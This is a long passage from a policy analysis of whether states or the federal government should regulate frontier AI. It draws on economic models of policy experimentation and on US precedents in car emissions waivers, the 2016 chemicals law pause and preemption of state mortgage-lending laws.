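The calculation assumes that four states will volunteer. Economists have questioned this at least since Rose-Ackerman's *Risk Taking and Reelection* (1980). In that paper's model, politicians want to stay in office, and their rewards depend on how well their policies perform compared with their neighbors'. A politician who tries something new bears the risk of failure, while neighbors can wait and copy a success. This free-riding weakens the incentive to go first.

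*Does Government Decentralization Increase Policy Innovation?* (Strumpf 2002) models governments that respond to one another's choices. The basic model has two regions and two periods. In each period, a policymaker chooses between a safe policy with a known payoff of zero and an experimental one. The experimental policy's payoff is the sum of a lasting effect, which policymakers want to learn, and a random fluctuation in each period that obscures it. The lasting effects in the two regions have correlation ρ. When ρ is near 1, a policy that works in one region almost certainly works in the other. Under decentralization, each policymaker is responsible for one region and can observe the other's results. Under centralization, a single policymaker is responsible for both regions and must use the same policy in each.

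A region gains less from its own trial when its neighbor is already running one, so both may hold back. Strumpf proved that the central government experiments more than the regions do when the similarity between regions, ρ, is above a certain positive threshold. Similar regions have more reason to wait because they can learn more from each other's trials, and a uniform trial suits them better. The threshold falls as the number of regions grows, so having more regions does not necessarily favor local experimentation.

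But the result can reverse when there are several experimental policies to choose from. A region then learns more by trying a policy its neighbor is not trying, so regions that want to benefit from each other's trials have reason to run different experiments. The central government can still test only one policy at a time.

AI rules fit both versions of the model. People in every state use the same few large AI systems, so a test that catches a dangerous system for California would presumably do so for Georgia, and ρ should be high. That favors federal experiments. But legislators have many candidate rules, from incident reports to outside audits, which favors the states. The federal advantage in Strumpf's model also requires a central government willing to try an uncertain policy and drop it if it fails. Congress would lose that advantage if it passed one AI law and left it unchanged for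 a decade.

Models of politicians' motives differ on whether similarity between districts favors central control. *Laboratories of Democracy*, a paper in *American Economic Journal: Microeconomics*, models politicians who care about their careers. If a strong reputation brings disproportionately large rewards, and voters cannot easily see how politicians make policy, local politicians try a wider range of policies than national ones do. In that model, decentralization produces more learning only when the districts are similar enough, whereas in Strumpf's basic model similarity favors the center. The results differ because officials in Strumpf's model mainly want to avoid the burden of a policy trial, while career-minded politicians may want to build a reputation with one. For example, a governor with national ambitions may be glad to sign the country's first law on an issue.

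Legal scholars, including Galle and Leahy (2009) in *Laboratories of Democracy?*, have also studied policy innovation by decentralized governments. Tyler and Gerken accept that states lack resources and have reason to free-ride, but they think the usual account omits the networks of interest groups, activists and funders. They see these networks as the real laboratories because they perform most of the tasks needed to pass new policies. This makes free-riding less of an obstacle, since a national group that drafts a bill does not care which state goes first. But the group will usually offer the same bill to every state, so the country may get many state laws with few differences between them.

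### Trial first, one rule later

States might also test the wrong policies. Callander and Harstad examined this with a model of two districts that disagree, for example, about how far a health reform should rely on markets. The districts' ideal policies are points on a line, a distance h apart. Each district first chooses a policy on the line, then decides whether to experiment with it at a cost k. An experiment succeeds with probability p, and success raises the policy's value by 1. Both districts then see the results, and each adopts its own policy or its neighbor's. A district loses more the farther its adopted policy is from its ideal.

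Unless their tastes are very far apart, the districts would do best by moving their trials toward each other, so that either could use the other's success. Left alone, they never do this, and if their tastes are moderately close, they move their trials apart. Each district wants its neighbor to run a trial instead of waiting to copy, so it makes its own policy less attractive to the neighbor, even if that means going past the policy it would itself prefer. As their tastes get closer, copying becomes more tempting and the districts move their trials farther apart. When their tastes are very close, one district experiments and the other waits.

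Callander and Harstad then suppose that a central government will impose one of the two policies on both districts after the trials. The government prefers a successful policy to a failed one, and otherwise picks whichever is closer to the median voter's ideal. Imposing one policy is always inefficient once the results are in, because it forces one district to accept a policy that may not suit it. But the prospect can improve the trials. A district that experiments successfully has a better chance of keeping its policy and seeing it imposed on its neighbor, so the two districts compete in what Callander and Harstad call a policy tournament.

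In the numerical example, p is 1/3, k is 1/4 and the loss from distance is the distance squared. If the districts' ideals are 0.3 apart, the formulas imply that each district acting alone would place its trial 0.27 beyond its ideal point. With a common policy to follow, it would go only 0.13 beyond, and its expected payoff would rise from 0.18 to 0.21. Once the ideals are more than about 0.35 apart, the loss from forcing one district to adopt the other's policy exceeds the gain from better trials.

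This is a serious argument for a federal ceiling, but only for one that follows state trials and gives the states something to compete for. If Congress bars state rules before anyone has tried them, there is no tournament. The House bills borrow heavily from the three state frontier laws, so in a sense those states have won, though there has been little time to see how well their laws work.

The argument also holds only if trials usually fail. With two districts, later harmonization can help only if p, the chance that a trial succeeds, is below one half, because a district whose neighbor will probably succeed has less reason to compete. With n districts, Callander and Harstad find that leaving them alone is always better if n is at least 1/p. For fifty states, harmonization could help only if each trial had less than a 2 percent chance of success. But in the two-district model, if having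 the same policy is valuable enough in itself, harmonization is better whatever it does to the trials. So for a country with many states, the case for a ceiling depends mainly on how much uniformity saves and much less on the tournament.

### Whether governments copy what works

Governments copy one another, but the spread of a rule does not show that anyone checked whether it worked. Strumpf recounts that ten states copied California's 1931 Fair Trade Law word for word, including two serious typographical errors.

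Better evidence of learning comes from children's health insurance. Volden (2006), in *States as Policy Laboratories*, studied how states changed their versions of the Children's Health Insurance Program from 1998 to 2001. Researchers usually follow each state until it adopts a policy, but Volden analyzed pairs of states, an approach that Gilardi and Füglister (2008) explain in *Empirical Modeling of Policy Diffusion in Federal States*. Volden could then test whether, say, Ohio moved toward Pennsylvania's policy, and whether it was more likely to do so if Pennsylvania's had succeeded.

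Volden studied states that were running versions of the same program at the same time, and found strong evidence that they were more likely to emulate successful policies than failing ones. Evidence of success mattered most for changes that cut the program's costs, and it mattered more when legislatures made the changes than when administrative agencies did. According to Callander and Harstad, Volden also found that successes spread among similar states. AI laws are harder for legislators to compare than these versions of a single program were.

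Researchers find learning harder to identify when they cannot measure each government's results. In *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion*, Shipan and Volden (2008) examined three kinds of antismoking rules in the 675 largest American cities between 1975 and 2000. They tested four reasons why a rule spreads: officials may learn that it worked elsewhere, they may worry about losing business to nearby cities, they may want their city to resemble a bigger one, or a state government may force the city to act. Shipan and Volden compare learning to avoiding a hot stove after seeing someone touch it, and imitation to jumping off a garage roof because an older brother did.

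They found evidence for all four. Larger cities were better at learning, worried less about losing business and were less likely to imitate. The effect of imitation also faded sooner than the others. But they had no measure of each city's success, so they used how widely other cities in the same state had adopted a rule as a measure of the opportunity to learn. They defend this choice by noting that later research showed antismoking laws to be effective and that few cities repealed them. That is reasonable for smoking, but wide adoption of an AI rule whose effects are still unknown could mean only that the rule was popular.

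The smoking study also covers preemption. State laws that barred cities from going further than the state were common, and Shipan and Volden describe them as a deliberate tobacco industry strategy against increasingly strict local rules. Cities under these laws had little reason to pass a stronger law they could not enforce.

Where cities could set their own rules, states sometimes adopted them. In *Bottom-Up Federalism* (2006), Shipan and Volden asked whether city smoking laws made a state law more likely, by building momentum, or less likely, by relieving the pressure for one. The effect varied by state. *Health policy diffusion both horizontal and vertical*, a summary from the University of Michigan's Ford School, reports that city policies spread to the state level where legislatures were professional and health advocates were well organized. Local trials can therefore lead to a common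 rule, but only where the state legislature is capable and advocates press it to act.

### Copying along party lines

American states may now pay less attention to results than they did when Volden studied them. DellaVigna and Kim (2025), in *Policy Diffusion and Polarization across U.S. States*, traced 602 state laws from the 1950s to 2020. For each state that had not yet adopted a law, they estimated the chance of it doing so in a given year. They then measured whether states close to it in geography, population and economy, voting or party control had adopted the law more often than chance would predict. The measure runs from −1 to +1 for each kind of closeness, so the estimates can be compared with one another.

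Geography mattered about as much in the 2010s (a coefficient of 0.42) as in the 1970s (0.36). The coefficient for similarity in presidential voting rose from 0.07 in the 1980s to 0.48 in the 2010s. The strongest predictor in the 2010s, at 0.64, was earlier adoption by states under the same party's full control. Moving from 0 to 1 on this party measure multiplied the odds of adoption by about 1.9, compared with 1.5 for geography. The party effect held only for states where one party controlled the governorship and both legislative chambers.

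Voters' opinions do not seem to explain the change. When DellaVigna and Kim accounted for migration between states and for voters' policy views, the party coefficient for the last two decades fell only from 0.58 to 0.55. They also found that after 1990, when one party took full control of a state, the state became about 2 percentage points more likely to adopt a law that leaned that party's way, relative to one that leaned the other way. That is a large shift, because a state's average chance of adopting a given law is about 5 percent a year. Taking full control had no such effect between 1950 and 1989.

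The expansion of Medicaid under the Affordable Care Act shows how partisanship can affect which states adopt a policy. The federal government offered to pay the full cost of covering newly eligible people until 2016 and 90 percent afterwards. Republican-voting states were slower to accept, even though a larger share of their residents stood to benefit. When Congress created Medicaid in the 1960s, 37 states joined within two years, and a state's politics did not predict when it joined.

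Partisan copying need not do much damage to the laboratories argument. Suppose the four states in the worked example form two pairs, and each state copies only from its partner. The total falls only from 92.5 to 90.7, because each pair still tests two rules and keeps the better one. Partisan copying does real harm when states adopt an ally's rule whether or not it worked, and there is some sign that they do. For the laws that economists had evaluated, DellaVigna and Kim found that party had become more important in the spread of both effective and ineffective policies. But they could not observe the effectiveness of most laws in their data, and they caution that most of their results are descriptive, so their findings do not show that states have stopped learning.

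They also simulated how a hypothetical policy introduced by California in 2000 would spread. With the patterns of the 1990s, it spread mainly through the West, but with those of the 2010s it spread to Oregon, Washington and the Democratic Northeast, and Utah and Arizona became less likely to adopt it. The frontier AI laws fit the later pattern so far, since California, New York and Illinois all vote Democratic in presidential elections, though three states are too few to prove much. A Republican legislature that tested a different approach would add more knowledge than a fourth state with the same law.

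The speed of copying also matters. In the worked example, every state adopts the winning rule after a year. But at an average rate of 5 percent of the remaining states a year, only about 40 percent of states would have adopted a law after ten years. That average includes laws that weren't worth copying, but it suggests that a patchwork of state rules can last much longer than it takes to test them.

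States also learn about politics from one another. *The Perils of Experimentation* (Livermore, 2017) distinguishes information that helps officials judge a policy from political information, which can do harm. Officials might learn from another state's AI law how well a rule protects people, or lobbyists might learn which arguments could defeat a similar rule elsewhere.

### Trials that a central government runs

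A central government could in principle use different policies in different places, although Strumpf assumed it must use one everywhere. A national government that tested four rules in four regions would earn the same 92.5 as four independent states, and it could then order the rest of the country to adopt the best one. Chinese ministries have worked roughly this way since the 1980s, trying policies in selected places before deciding whether to extend them nationwide.

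Wang and Yang (2021), in *Policy Experimentation in China*, used 19,812 government documents to identify 633 policy trials in China between 1980 and 2020. About 54 percent became national policy. The National Development and Reform Commission, which oversees many of the trials, says the sites should be fairly representative of the country. Yet in 80.7 percent of the trials, the chosen places were richer on average than those left out. For example, a carbon-trading scheme began in 2011 in Beijing, Shanghai and a few other highly developed places before going national in 2021.

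Officials had personal reasons to choose favorable sites. Local politicians who took part in a successful trial were 22.3 percent more likely to be promoted. When a new minister had previously worked in a province, the ministry assigned that province 28.8 percent more trials. Local governments also spent about 5 percent more on the relevant policy area during a trial, and Wang and Yang found no matching increase elsewhere when the policy went national. Part of a policy's apparent success in trials therefore came from extra money and effort.

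The central government did not fully correct for this. Ministries were more likely to extend a policy nationwide if a trial site received a windfall from land sales, even though the windfall had nothing to do with the policy's merits. After a policy went national, places that resembled the trial sites benefited more than others. China had differing rules, recorded outcomes and a government eager to copy success, but it learned less than it could have because the comparison groups were poor.

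American states choose for themselves when to experiment, which avoids the ministers' favoritism but does not guarantee a representative sample. In China, sites that volunteered were less typical than those the central government assigned. DellaVigna and Kim found no evidence that larger or richer American states are generally more likely to go first. Frontier AI is an exception so far, because the states that went first, California, New York and Illinois, are among the six most populous. An incident-reporting rule that works when a large state's officials read the reports may achieve much less in a state that can spare only one lawyer to read them.

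## Cars and chemicals: state rules that led national ones

California was the first state to limit exhaust from cars, and since 1967 Congress has let it test stricter limits than the federal ones. Few American programs better fit Brandeis's description of states as laboratories. Congress took a different approach to chemicals in 2016, when it told states to stop passing new restrictions on certain substances while a federal agency studied them. That is the closest American law has come to a moratorium on state AI rules.

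### How California kept its own car rules

California issued its first limits on vehicle emissions in the early 1960s because of smog over Los Angeles. Carmakers opposed them and then, according to Fu and Phillips-Robins, argued that California was a special case that no other government needed to follow. The carmakers began asking for national standards once New York and Pennsylvania were considering their own limits. Congress authorized federal standards in 1965, and two years later it barred every state except California from setting its own.

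Congress made the exception partly to learn from it. Judge Beryl Howell recounts the history in *California v. United States Environmental Protection Agency*, a September 2026 ruling of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. In 1967, Senator George Murphy of California promised that the state would be "a testing agent for various types of controls" and that the whole country would benefit from the research. Limiting the tests to one state spared carmakers a patchwork of state rules.

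To use the exception, California must determine that its standards, taken together, protect health at least as well as the federal ones, and then apply to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for a waiver. The EPA can refuse only if it finds that this determination was arbitrary, that California does not need its own standards to meet "compelling and extraordinary conditions", or that the standards are inconsistent with the part of the act that governs federal ones. The agency has granted more than 100 waivers and refused only one in full.

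In 1977 Congress let other states adopt California's standards, provided they copied them exactly and gave carmakers two years' notice. No state may write a third standard. By May 2025, 17 states and the District of Columbia had adopted at least some of California's rules, and the states that follow California accounted for 39.7 percent of new cars and other light vehicles registered nationally. According to Fu and Phillips-Robins, carmakers had learned that they could manage with two standards but not more. A limit of two standards need not reduce learning much, since two different rules provided most of the benefit of four in the earlier worked example.

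### What the rest of the country learned

Federal regulators borrowed most of their first emission standards from California. In 1988, California also required new cars to have on-board diagnostics, devices that detect when a car's emission controls are failing, and Congress ordered them nationwide two years later.

The federal government played a larger role in the adoption of the catalytic converter, which makes much of the harmful gas in car exhaust less harmful. The Clean Air Act of 1970 required cuts of about 90 percent in the main pollutants from cars, and converters were the industry's most practical way to comply. In 1973 the EPA postponed the national deadline by a year and set tighter interim limits for California than for other states, so that carmakers would try converters on a large scale there first.

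California learned from a failure with electric cars. In 1990 it required that 2 percent of the cars the largest carmakers offered for sale in the state in 1998 produce no exhaust, rising to 10 percent in 2003. It dropped the early targets in 1996 because batteries were not good enough. The targets would probably have been harder to correct if Congress had written them into a national statute. California later set a much steeper quota, under which electric cars were to make up 35 percent of new sales in 2026 and 100 percent in 2035 (Jones Day, *Active Battle Over the California Clean Air Act Waiver Continues*, 2025). That quota never became a national rule. California's limits on greenhouse gases from cars had more influence, and the federal government adopted national limits in 2010, a year after the EPA let California enforce its own.

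These case histories cannot show how federal rules would have developed if California had lost its powers in 1967. Cleaner air in Los Angeles does not prove that those powers made the difference, because federal limits tightened over the same decades. But California needed only its own large market, not a comparison group, to find out whether carmakers could build a device that worked and sell it at an affordable price.

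Exhaust is also easy to measure. A technician can run a car on rollers in a laboratory and record the grams of pollutant it emits per mile, years before anyone can detect a change in public health. Regulators have no comparable test for how many users a chatbot will harm.

### Iterative federalism and the buyers elsewhere

In *Iterative Federalism and Climate Change*, the law professor Ann Carlson (2008) calls this arrangement iterative federalism. Federal law singles out one state, or a small group of states, to regulate ahead of the rest, and the two levels of government then respond to each other over many rounds. California tightens a limit, the EPA reviews it, other states copy it, and federal regulators may adopt a version nationwide, after which California tightens again. In Carlson's account, neither level produced the important rules alone. The arrangement also eases the free-riding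 problem, because Congress has already decided who goes first.

The main objection is that California's preferences end up binding people who cannot vote there. In a state that copies California's standards, dealers can sell only new cars that meet them. A federal court in New York held in 1993 that Congress knowingly accepted this when it allowed copying. Buyers in those states can at least vote out the officials who chose California's standards, but those officials must either adopt the standards unchanged or keep the federal ones.

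Buyers in the remaining states may pay too, because a carmaker that loses money on the electric cars it must sell in California could raise the price of its pickup trucks in Texas. The refiners' trade association made this argument when it opposed a waiver that the EPA granted in 2013. It estimated that the electric-car rule would cost buyers across the country well over $100 million. Since $100 million is less than $10 for each new vehicle sold nationally in a year, the objection is strong only if the true cost was many times higher. The association's members also sell gasoline, which gave them their own reason to object. Jones Day notes that in June 2025 the Supreme Court allowed energy companies to sue over a California waiver.

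The dispute intensified when California sought to regulate greenhouse gases. Smog over Los Angeles was clearly California's problem, but an article published by the Federalist Society argued that climate change is not a local or even a national problem, so it was unclear whether the EPA could grant a waiver for it. The EPA granted one in 2009, accepting that warming worsened California's ozone, water shortages and wildfires. The objection matters more if the waiver is meant to let Californians solve a local problem than if it is meant for learning, since a state can test a rule without suffering more than other states from the problem. State rules on catastrophic AI risk would face the same objection, because a dangerous model threatens Ohio about as much as California.

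Fu and Phillips-Robins think Congress has good reason to override an outlier state's rule only if the rule is also flawed in substance and likely to become the national standard in practice. California's rules often meet the second condition, so the argument is usually about whether they are flawed.

### Congress takes back three waivers

The federal government has tried twice to withdraw California's powers. In 2019 the first Trump administration, which wanted one national standard, cancelled the parts of the 2013 waiver that covered greenhouse gases and electric cars. But Honda, Ford, Volvo, BMW and Volkswagen made their own agreements with California to keep cutting emissions, partly because they had already invested in doing so. The EPA restored the waiver in 2022 under President Biden.

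The second attempt went through Congress. Under the Congressional Review Act of 1996, Congress can cancel recent agency rules by a simple majority in each chamber, without the 60 votes that most Senate legislation needs. In February 2025 the EPA said it would send Congress three California waivers as "rules", although it had long held that waivers were not rules. The Government Accountability Office, which advises Congress on such questions, concluded that the act did not cover the waivers, and the Senate's parliamentarian agreed. The Senate used a procedural vote to get around that advice, both chambers passed resolutions cancelling the waivers, and President Trump signed them on June 12, 2025.

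The resolutions ended California's electric-car quota, a similar quota for trucks and limits on nitrogen oxides from heavy engines. They are also harder to undo than the 2019 withdrawal, because the act forbids an agency to reissue a cancelled rule in "substantially the same" form unless Congress passes a new law. A later president could not simply restore the waivers, as Biden did after the 2019 withdrawal.

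Had the car quota taken effect, researchers could have compared car prices and sales in California and the 11 other states in the dispute with those in the rest of the country from 2026 onward. Those 12 states make up 29 percent of national new-vehicle sales, according to ARY News' *US automakers caught in crossfire of Trump, California EV battle*. The country did not get a stricter federal rule in exchange, since the federal government also made it easier for carmakers to sell gasoline cars.

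California and ten other states sued on the day Trump signed. The government responded that "California lost a vote in Congress. That does not violate the law," according to Bloomberg Law's *EPA Defends Move to Deny California's Vehicle Emissions Waivers* (2025). The court heard arguments in February 2026 on whether to dismiss the case, as shown in the Oregon Department of Justice's timeline, *Vehicle Emissions Standards*. In July, an appeals court ruled that three trade groups representing carmakers or dealers were entitled to join the case, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *California v. United States*. The case was still pending in November.

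Meanwhile the EPA targeted older waivers. In June 2026 it sent Congress four more, including the 2009 greenhouse gas waiver and one for lawn and garden equipment, and said that earlier administrations had denied Congress its chance to review them (EPA, 2026). In July it sent two on ships and harbor craft. California sued again, and on September 2 Judge Howell ordered the agency to withdraw its reclassification of the four June waivers while the case continues. The EPA had argued both that it had reclassified the waivers as rules and that it had merely sent Congress a report, which Howell called "Orwellian doublethink". Nine days later Howell also found that the EPA had improperly sent Congress the ship and harbor craft waivers.

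The administration appealed on September 15 (Shepardson 2026, *Trump administration appeals ruling blocking EPA from sending California auto emissions rules*). Senate Majority Leader John Thune and other senior Republicans asked the appeals court on November 4 to overturn Howell's September 2 ruling. By then the Senate had effectively run out of time to repeal the four waivers by the fast route (Shepardson 2026, *Republicans ask appeals court to overturn California EPA waiver ruling*).

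California's suit over the first three waivers may be harder to win. In Legal Planet's *Judge Smacks Down EPA’s Attempt to Revoke Six of California’s Waivers*, Carlson points out that the court would have to overturn an act of Congress, whereas Howell only had to restrain an agency. The episode also shows that iterative federalism depends on a federal government willing to continue it. Karapin (2024) lists Carlson's term alongside rivals such as "contested federalism", which fits the past two years better.

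### Chemicals before 2016

The Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) of 1976 gave the EPA power to restrict industrial chemicals but made that power hard to use. The agency banned most uses of asbestos in 1989, but two years later a federal appeals court threw out the ban because the EPA had not adequately considered milder measures, such as labels. *What the New TSCA Has Accomplished* describes the agency's later attempts to regulate existing chemicals as largely unsuccessful. Because the EPA seldom regulated chemicals, it seldom preempted state rules.

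In 2009 Minnesota banned bisphenol A, a plastics ingredient that can mimic the hormone estrogen, from baby bottles and toddlers' cups, and other states followed. In 2012 the Food and Drug Administration withdrew its approval for those uses at the chemical industry's request, because manufacturers had already stopped using it. The agency did not declare bisphenol A unsafe. The state bans had helped show that companies could do without the chemical, but not that children were healthier as a result. Some substitutes, such as bisphenol S, are chemically similar and may carry similar risks.

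States acted on PFAS, a large family of long-lasting chemicals that repel grease and water, mostly after Congress rewrote the chemicals law in 2016. Washington State restricted them in food packaging and firefighting foam in 2018, and Maine passed a much broader ban in 2021, to take effect in stages. The law's pause on new state rules did not stop either state, because it applies only to chemicals the EPA has chosen for priority review, and the EPA had not chosen PFAS.

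### The pause on new state restrictions

Michal Freedhoff, who helped negotiate the 2016 amendment, recalled that manufacturers accepted more federal oversight in it largely to prevent a patchwork of state rules, according to Holland & Knight's *In the Headlines* (2026). The EPA must now select high-priority chemicals and evaluate their risks by a deadline. While it evaluates a chemical, states may not pass new restrictions on it.

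The U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade* sets out the rules. The pause on state action starts when the EPA publishes the scope of its evaluation, and it covers only the uses and hazards within that scope. It ends when the EPA publishes the evaluation or misses its deadline, whichever comes first. If the agency finds the chemical safe, preemption becomes permanent. If it finds an unreasonable risk, states can act until a federal restriction takes effect, and then preemption returns.

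The EPA has three years to finish an evaluation, with a possible six-month extension, and should publish the scope within the first six months. A pause should therefore last two and a half to three years. The first pauses covered 20 chemicals that the EPA had designated in December 2019. It published their scopes in the late summer of 2020, so those pauses ended by mid-2023, although the agency was still working on the evaluations.

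One of the 20 was 1,2-dichloroethane, which manufacturers use to make PVC plastic. The later dates below are based on Arnold & Porter's *The Chemical Compound* (2026), which lists a deadline of May 5, 2027 for a proposed federal rule and a year later for the final rule.

| Period | Federal review of 1,2-dichloroethane | Could a state pass a new restriction? |
|---|---|---|
| Before late summer 2020 | Scope not yet published | Yes |
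| Late summer 2020 to mid-2023 at the latest | Evaluation under way and within its deadline | Only with a waiver |
| From then to May 2026 | Evaluation overdue | Yes |
| May 2026 to about May 2028 | Risk found, federal rule in preparation | Yes |
| After the federal rule takes effect | Federal restriction in force | Only with a waiver, for the risks and uses the EPA addressed |

If the EPA meets its remaining deadlines, the whole process will have taken more than eight years, and the pause will have covered less than three of them. The next five high-priority chemicals, which the EPA designated in December 2024, could remain under a pause until mid-2028.

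### What the pause spared and what it blocked

Congress exempted several kinds of state rules from the pause. States can keep enforcing any restriction on a specific chemical that they imposed before April 22, 2016, and can keep acting under any state law in force on August 31, 2003. The second exemption covers California's Proposition 65, a 1986 law that requires warnings about chemicals that cause cancer or birth defects. A newer restriction also stays in force during the pause if the state passed it before the EPA published the scope of its review of the chemical, though a final federal decision can still override it. The lawyers Gotting and Votaw calculated that such a restriction might stay in place for up to seven years.

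The pause did not apply to the first ten chemicals that the EPA evaluated under the new law, or to evaluations that manufacturers requested, as the Washington State Department of Health's *Pre-emption question* (2025) explains. The EPA's decisions on chemicals just entering the market do not preempt states, and about 700 enter each year, according to the Environmental Defense Fund (2016).

A state can also apply for a waiver from the pause. The EPA must grant it if the state's concern rests on peer-reviewed science and the restriction would not unduly burden interstate commerce or violate federal law. A state that acted early enough qualifies without meeting those tests. If the EPA does not decide within 110 days, the state gets the waiver automatically.

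The amendment protects early warning much more than experimentation. It does not preempt injury suits, including those over a failure to warn. The Environmental Defense Fund said that preemption would never reach state rules on reporting, monitoring or disclosure, which is nearly right. States can demand information that federal law does not already require, but they cannot order companies to produce test data that would duplicate what the EPA has ordered. State reporting rules are useful partly because federal ones can be delayed. In May 2026 the EPA gave manufacturers of 16 chemicals another year to submit unpublished safety studies, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *EPA Extends TSCA Health and Safety Reporting Rule Deadline to 2027* (2026). The 16 include bisphenol A, according to The New Lede's *EPA delays reporting requirements for health-harming chemicals*.

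It is hard to tell how many state restrictions the pause blocked, because there is no record of bills that were never introduced. The best clue is what states did when they were free to act. Bloomberg Law's *Delays in EPA's Chemical Risk Analyses Invite State Regulations* (2026) reports that a missed EPA deadline opened the way for states to regulate more than a dozen chemicals, but that few states had developed comparable rules for them. So the pause was probably not blocking many state laws. But legislators may also have seen little point in passing a restriction that a federal rule would soon override, like the city councils that gave up on smoking laws their states had preempted. Either explanation would account for the inactivity, and there is no group of similar chemicals without the threat of preemption that could show which is right.

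Manufacturers have not received the uniformity they wanted either, because Congress made it depend on the EPA's speed and the agency has been slow. Bergeson & Campbell, a law firm, counts 38 chemicals in some stage of evaluation or federal rulemaking, with the EPA behind its statutory schedule. Freedhoff says chemicals do not move predictably through the process, which has led some states to consider their own frameworks.

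### How an AI moratorium would differ

The 2025 AI moratorium would have been far broader than the chemicals pause, which covers one substance at a time and ends if the agency misses its deadline. The moratorium would have applied whether or not any federal agency was studying the subject. The June 2026 House draft is closer to the pause in length, but its bar on state rules would not end early if federal regulators fell behind.

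The FRONTIER Act would do nearly the opposite of what Congress did for chemicals. In 2016 Congress stopped states from restricting a substance under review but let them keep requiring information about it. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from requiring information about catastrophic risk but might still let them impose outright prohibitions.

That difference matters because chemicals leave physical traces. Even if no state restricts a solvent, a laboratory can detect it in factory air, and doctors can find PFAS in a patient's blood. Many AI failures leave no trace that an outsider could measure, so officials may learn of them only from the company's report.

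## Mortgages and personal data: what happened when state protections were overridden or copied

Mortgage lending provides a comparison group, which the histories of cars and chemicals lack. In 2004 a federal regulator freed some lenders from state consumer laws, while their competitors, often in the same town, still had to obey them. Personal data provides more cases but weaker evidence. Congress has copied some state rules, left others alone, and in 2003 overrode one about two weeks before it was due to take effect.

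### The lending laws and the federal exemption

In 1994 Congress restricted the terms of very expensive mortgages, but it set the price thresholds so high that lenders could easily stay below them. *The Preemption Effect* (Ding, Quercia and colleagues, 2010) notes that lenders made virtually no loans above the thresholds in the years studied.

North Carolina passed the first comprehensive state law against predatory lending in 1999. Predatory lending includes making a loan without checking whether the borrower can repay it, charging exorbitant fees, and steering people into costlier loans than they qualify for. White, Reid and colleagues report in *The Impact of State Anti-Predatory Lending Laws on the Foreclosure Crisis* that 30 states had some kind of law by the end of 2007. Some did very little. Eight states merely copied the federal act, in several cases to stop their own cities from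 going further. Ding and colleagues count 20 states, plus the District of Columbia, with strong laws before 2007.

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a federal agency, regulates national banks. In August 2003 it ruled that Georgia's lending law did not apply to National City Bank or to the bank's subsidiary First Franklin, which made subprime loans (loans to borrowers with poor credit). A broader OCC rule, effective February 12, 2004, exempted all national banks and their subsidiaries from most state laws on mortgage terms. The OCC argued that complying with the growing number of state laws was expensive, especially for smaller banks that operated in several states. In place of those laws, federal supervisors relied on bank examinations and non-binding guidelines rather than an equally strict federal rule.

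The exemption let each national bank follow one set of rules across the country, but independent mortgage companies still had to follow state law, so lenders in the same state operated under different rules. One of the largest independents, New Century, warned investors that national banks "may not be subject to these laws" and could take some of its business.

This division helps researchers separate the effect of preemption from the wider housing boom. Lending standards were falling nearly everywhere in 2004, so if researchers only compared national banks' loans before and after the exemption, they would attribute the whole boom to preemption. But the exemption changed the rules only for national banks in states with strong laws. Researchers can compare those banks with independent companies in the same states to account for changes in the local market, and with national banks in other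 states to account for changes that affected national banks generally.

### Defaults on the exempt banks' loans

Ding and colleagues studied about 1.1 million mortgages that lenders made between 2002 and 2006 and then sold to private investors. Twenty-three percent of the borrowers fell at least 90 days behind between December 2006 and December 2008. The researchers compared the odds of default (the chance of defaulting divided by the chance of not defaulting), adjusting for credit scores, local house prices, unemployment and the size of the loan relative to the home's value.

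The clearest result was for fixed-rate refinancing loans, which homeowners use to replace an existing mortgage. Before the exemption, the odds of default on a national bank's loan in a strong-law state were 0.65 times the odds on a national bank's loan elsewhere. Afterwards the ratio was about 0.86, roughly 32 percent higher. The same ratio for independent companies, which still had to follow state law, rose by roughly 10 percent. Dividing 1.32 by 1.10 gives 1.20, so Ding and colleagues attributed a 20 percent increase in the odds of default to preemption.

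They found almost no effect on adjustable-rate refinancing loans, with an increase of about 1 percent in 2004 and none in 2005 and 2006. On loans for buying a home, national banks did about as well as the market trend or slightly better. A plausible explanation for the difference is that most state laws restricted refinancing much more than purchases, and North Carolina's covered only refinancing during these years, so an exemption should have had little effect on purchase loans.

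*The Impact of Federal Preemption of State Antipredatory Lending Laws* (Ding, Quercia and colleagues, 2012), the published version of the study, reports its most robust results for adjustable-rate refinancing, a category that showed almost no effect in the version from two years earlier. Both versions found that preemption made refinancing loans riskier, but the affected loan types differed. The direction of the effect is therefore more credible than the figure of 20 percent.

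The banks' behavior supports the same conclusion. In states with strong laws, national banks' odds of adding risky features to a fixed-rate refinancing loan rose by about half between 2002–2003 and 2005–2006, relative to national banks elsewhere. The corresponding rise for independent companies was 18 percent.

The sample leaves out mortgages that banks kept on their own books and loans that had ended by December 2006, including the quickest failures. JPMorgan Chase and HSBC also switched to national charters after the exemption, and other national banks bought independent mortgage companies, so some of the increase in risk may have come from risky lenders moving into the exempt group, while the older national banks changed less. This hardly matters to a state legislature, since its law stopped applying to those loans either way. If independent companies loosened their terms to compete with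 exempt banks, the study would understate the harm.

### The boom that came first

*Credit-Induced Boom and Bust* (Di Maggio and Kermani, 2017) examined whole local economies instead of individual loans. It measured national banks' share of home-purchase lending in each of 2,219 counties in 2003. The exemption should have mattered most in counties where that share was high and the state had a strong law. The paper compared those counties with low-share counties in the same state, then subtracted the corresponding difference in states without strong laws.

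In the counties most exposed to the exemption, annual lending rose 11 percent between 2004 and 2006. House prices grew about 3.3 percentage points a year faster, and employment in local businesses such as shops and restaurants rose 2.2 percent. Di Maggio and Kermani found no such pattern in states without strong lending laws, where the exemption should have made no difference. The effects on lending and house prices were only slightly smaller when they compared neighborhoods within ten miles of a border between a state with a strong law and one without.

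Then the effects reversed. Between 2007 and 2009, annual lending was 21 percent lower in the most exposed counties than in the least exposed, and house prices and employment fell further there too. During the boom, the share of borrowers seriously behind on their payments had been about 0.4 percentage points lower in the exposed counties, when the average was 1.25 percent. Between 2008 and 2010, it rose by 1.5 points more there, from a base of 4.8 percent. Di Maggio and Kermani suggest that easy credit first helped struggling borrowers keep up their payments, then left them with more debt than they could repay. They consider their evidence on the bust weaker than that on the boom because the exemption didn't change in 2007 in a way that could separate its effects from those of the wider crash.

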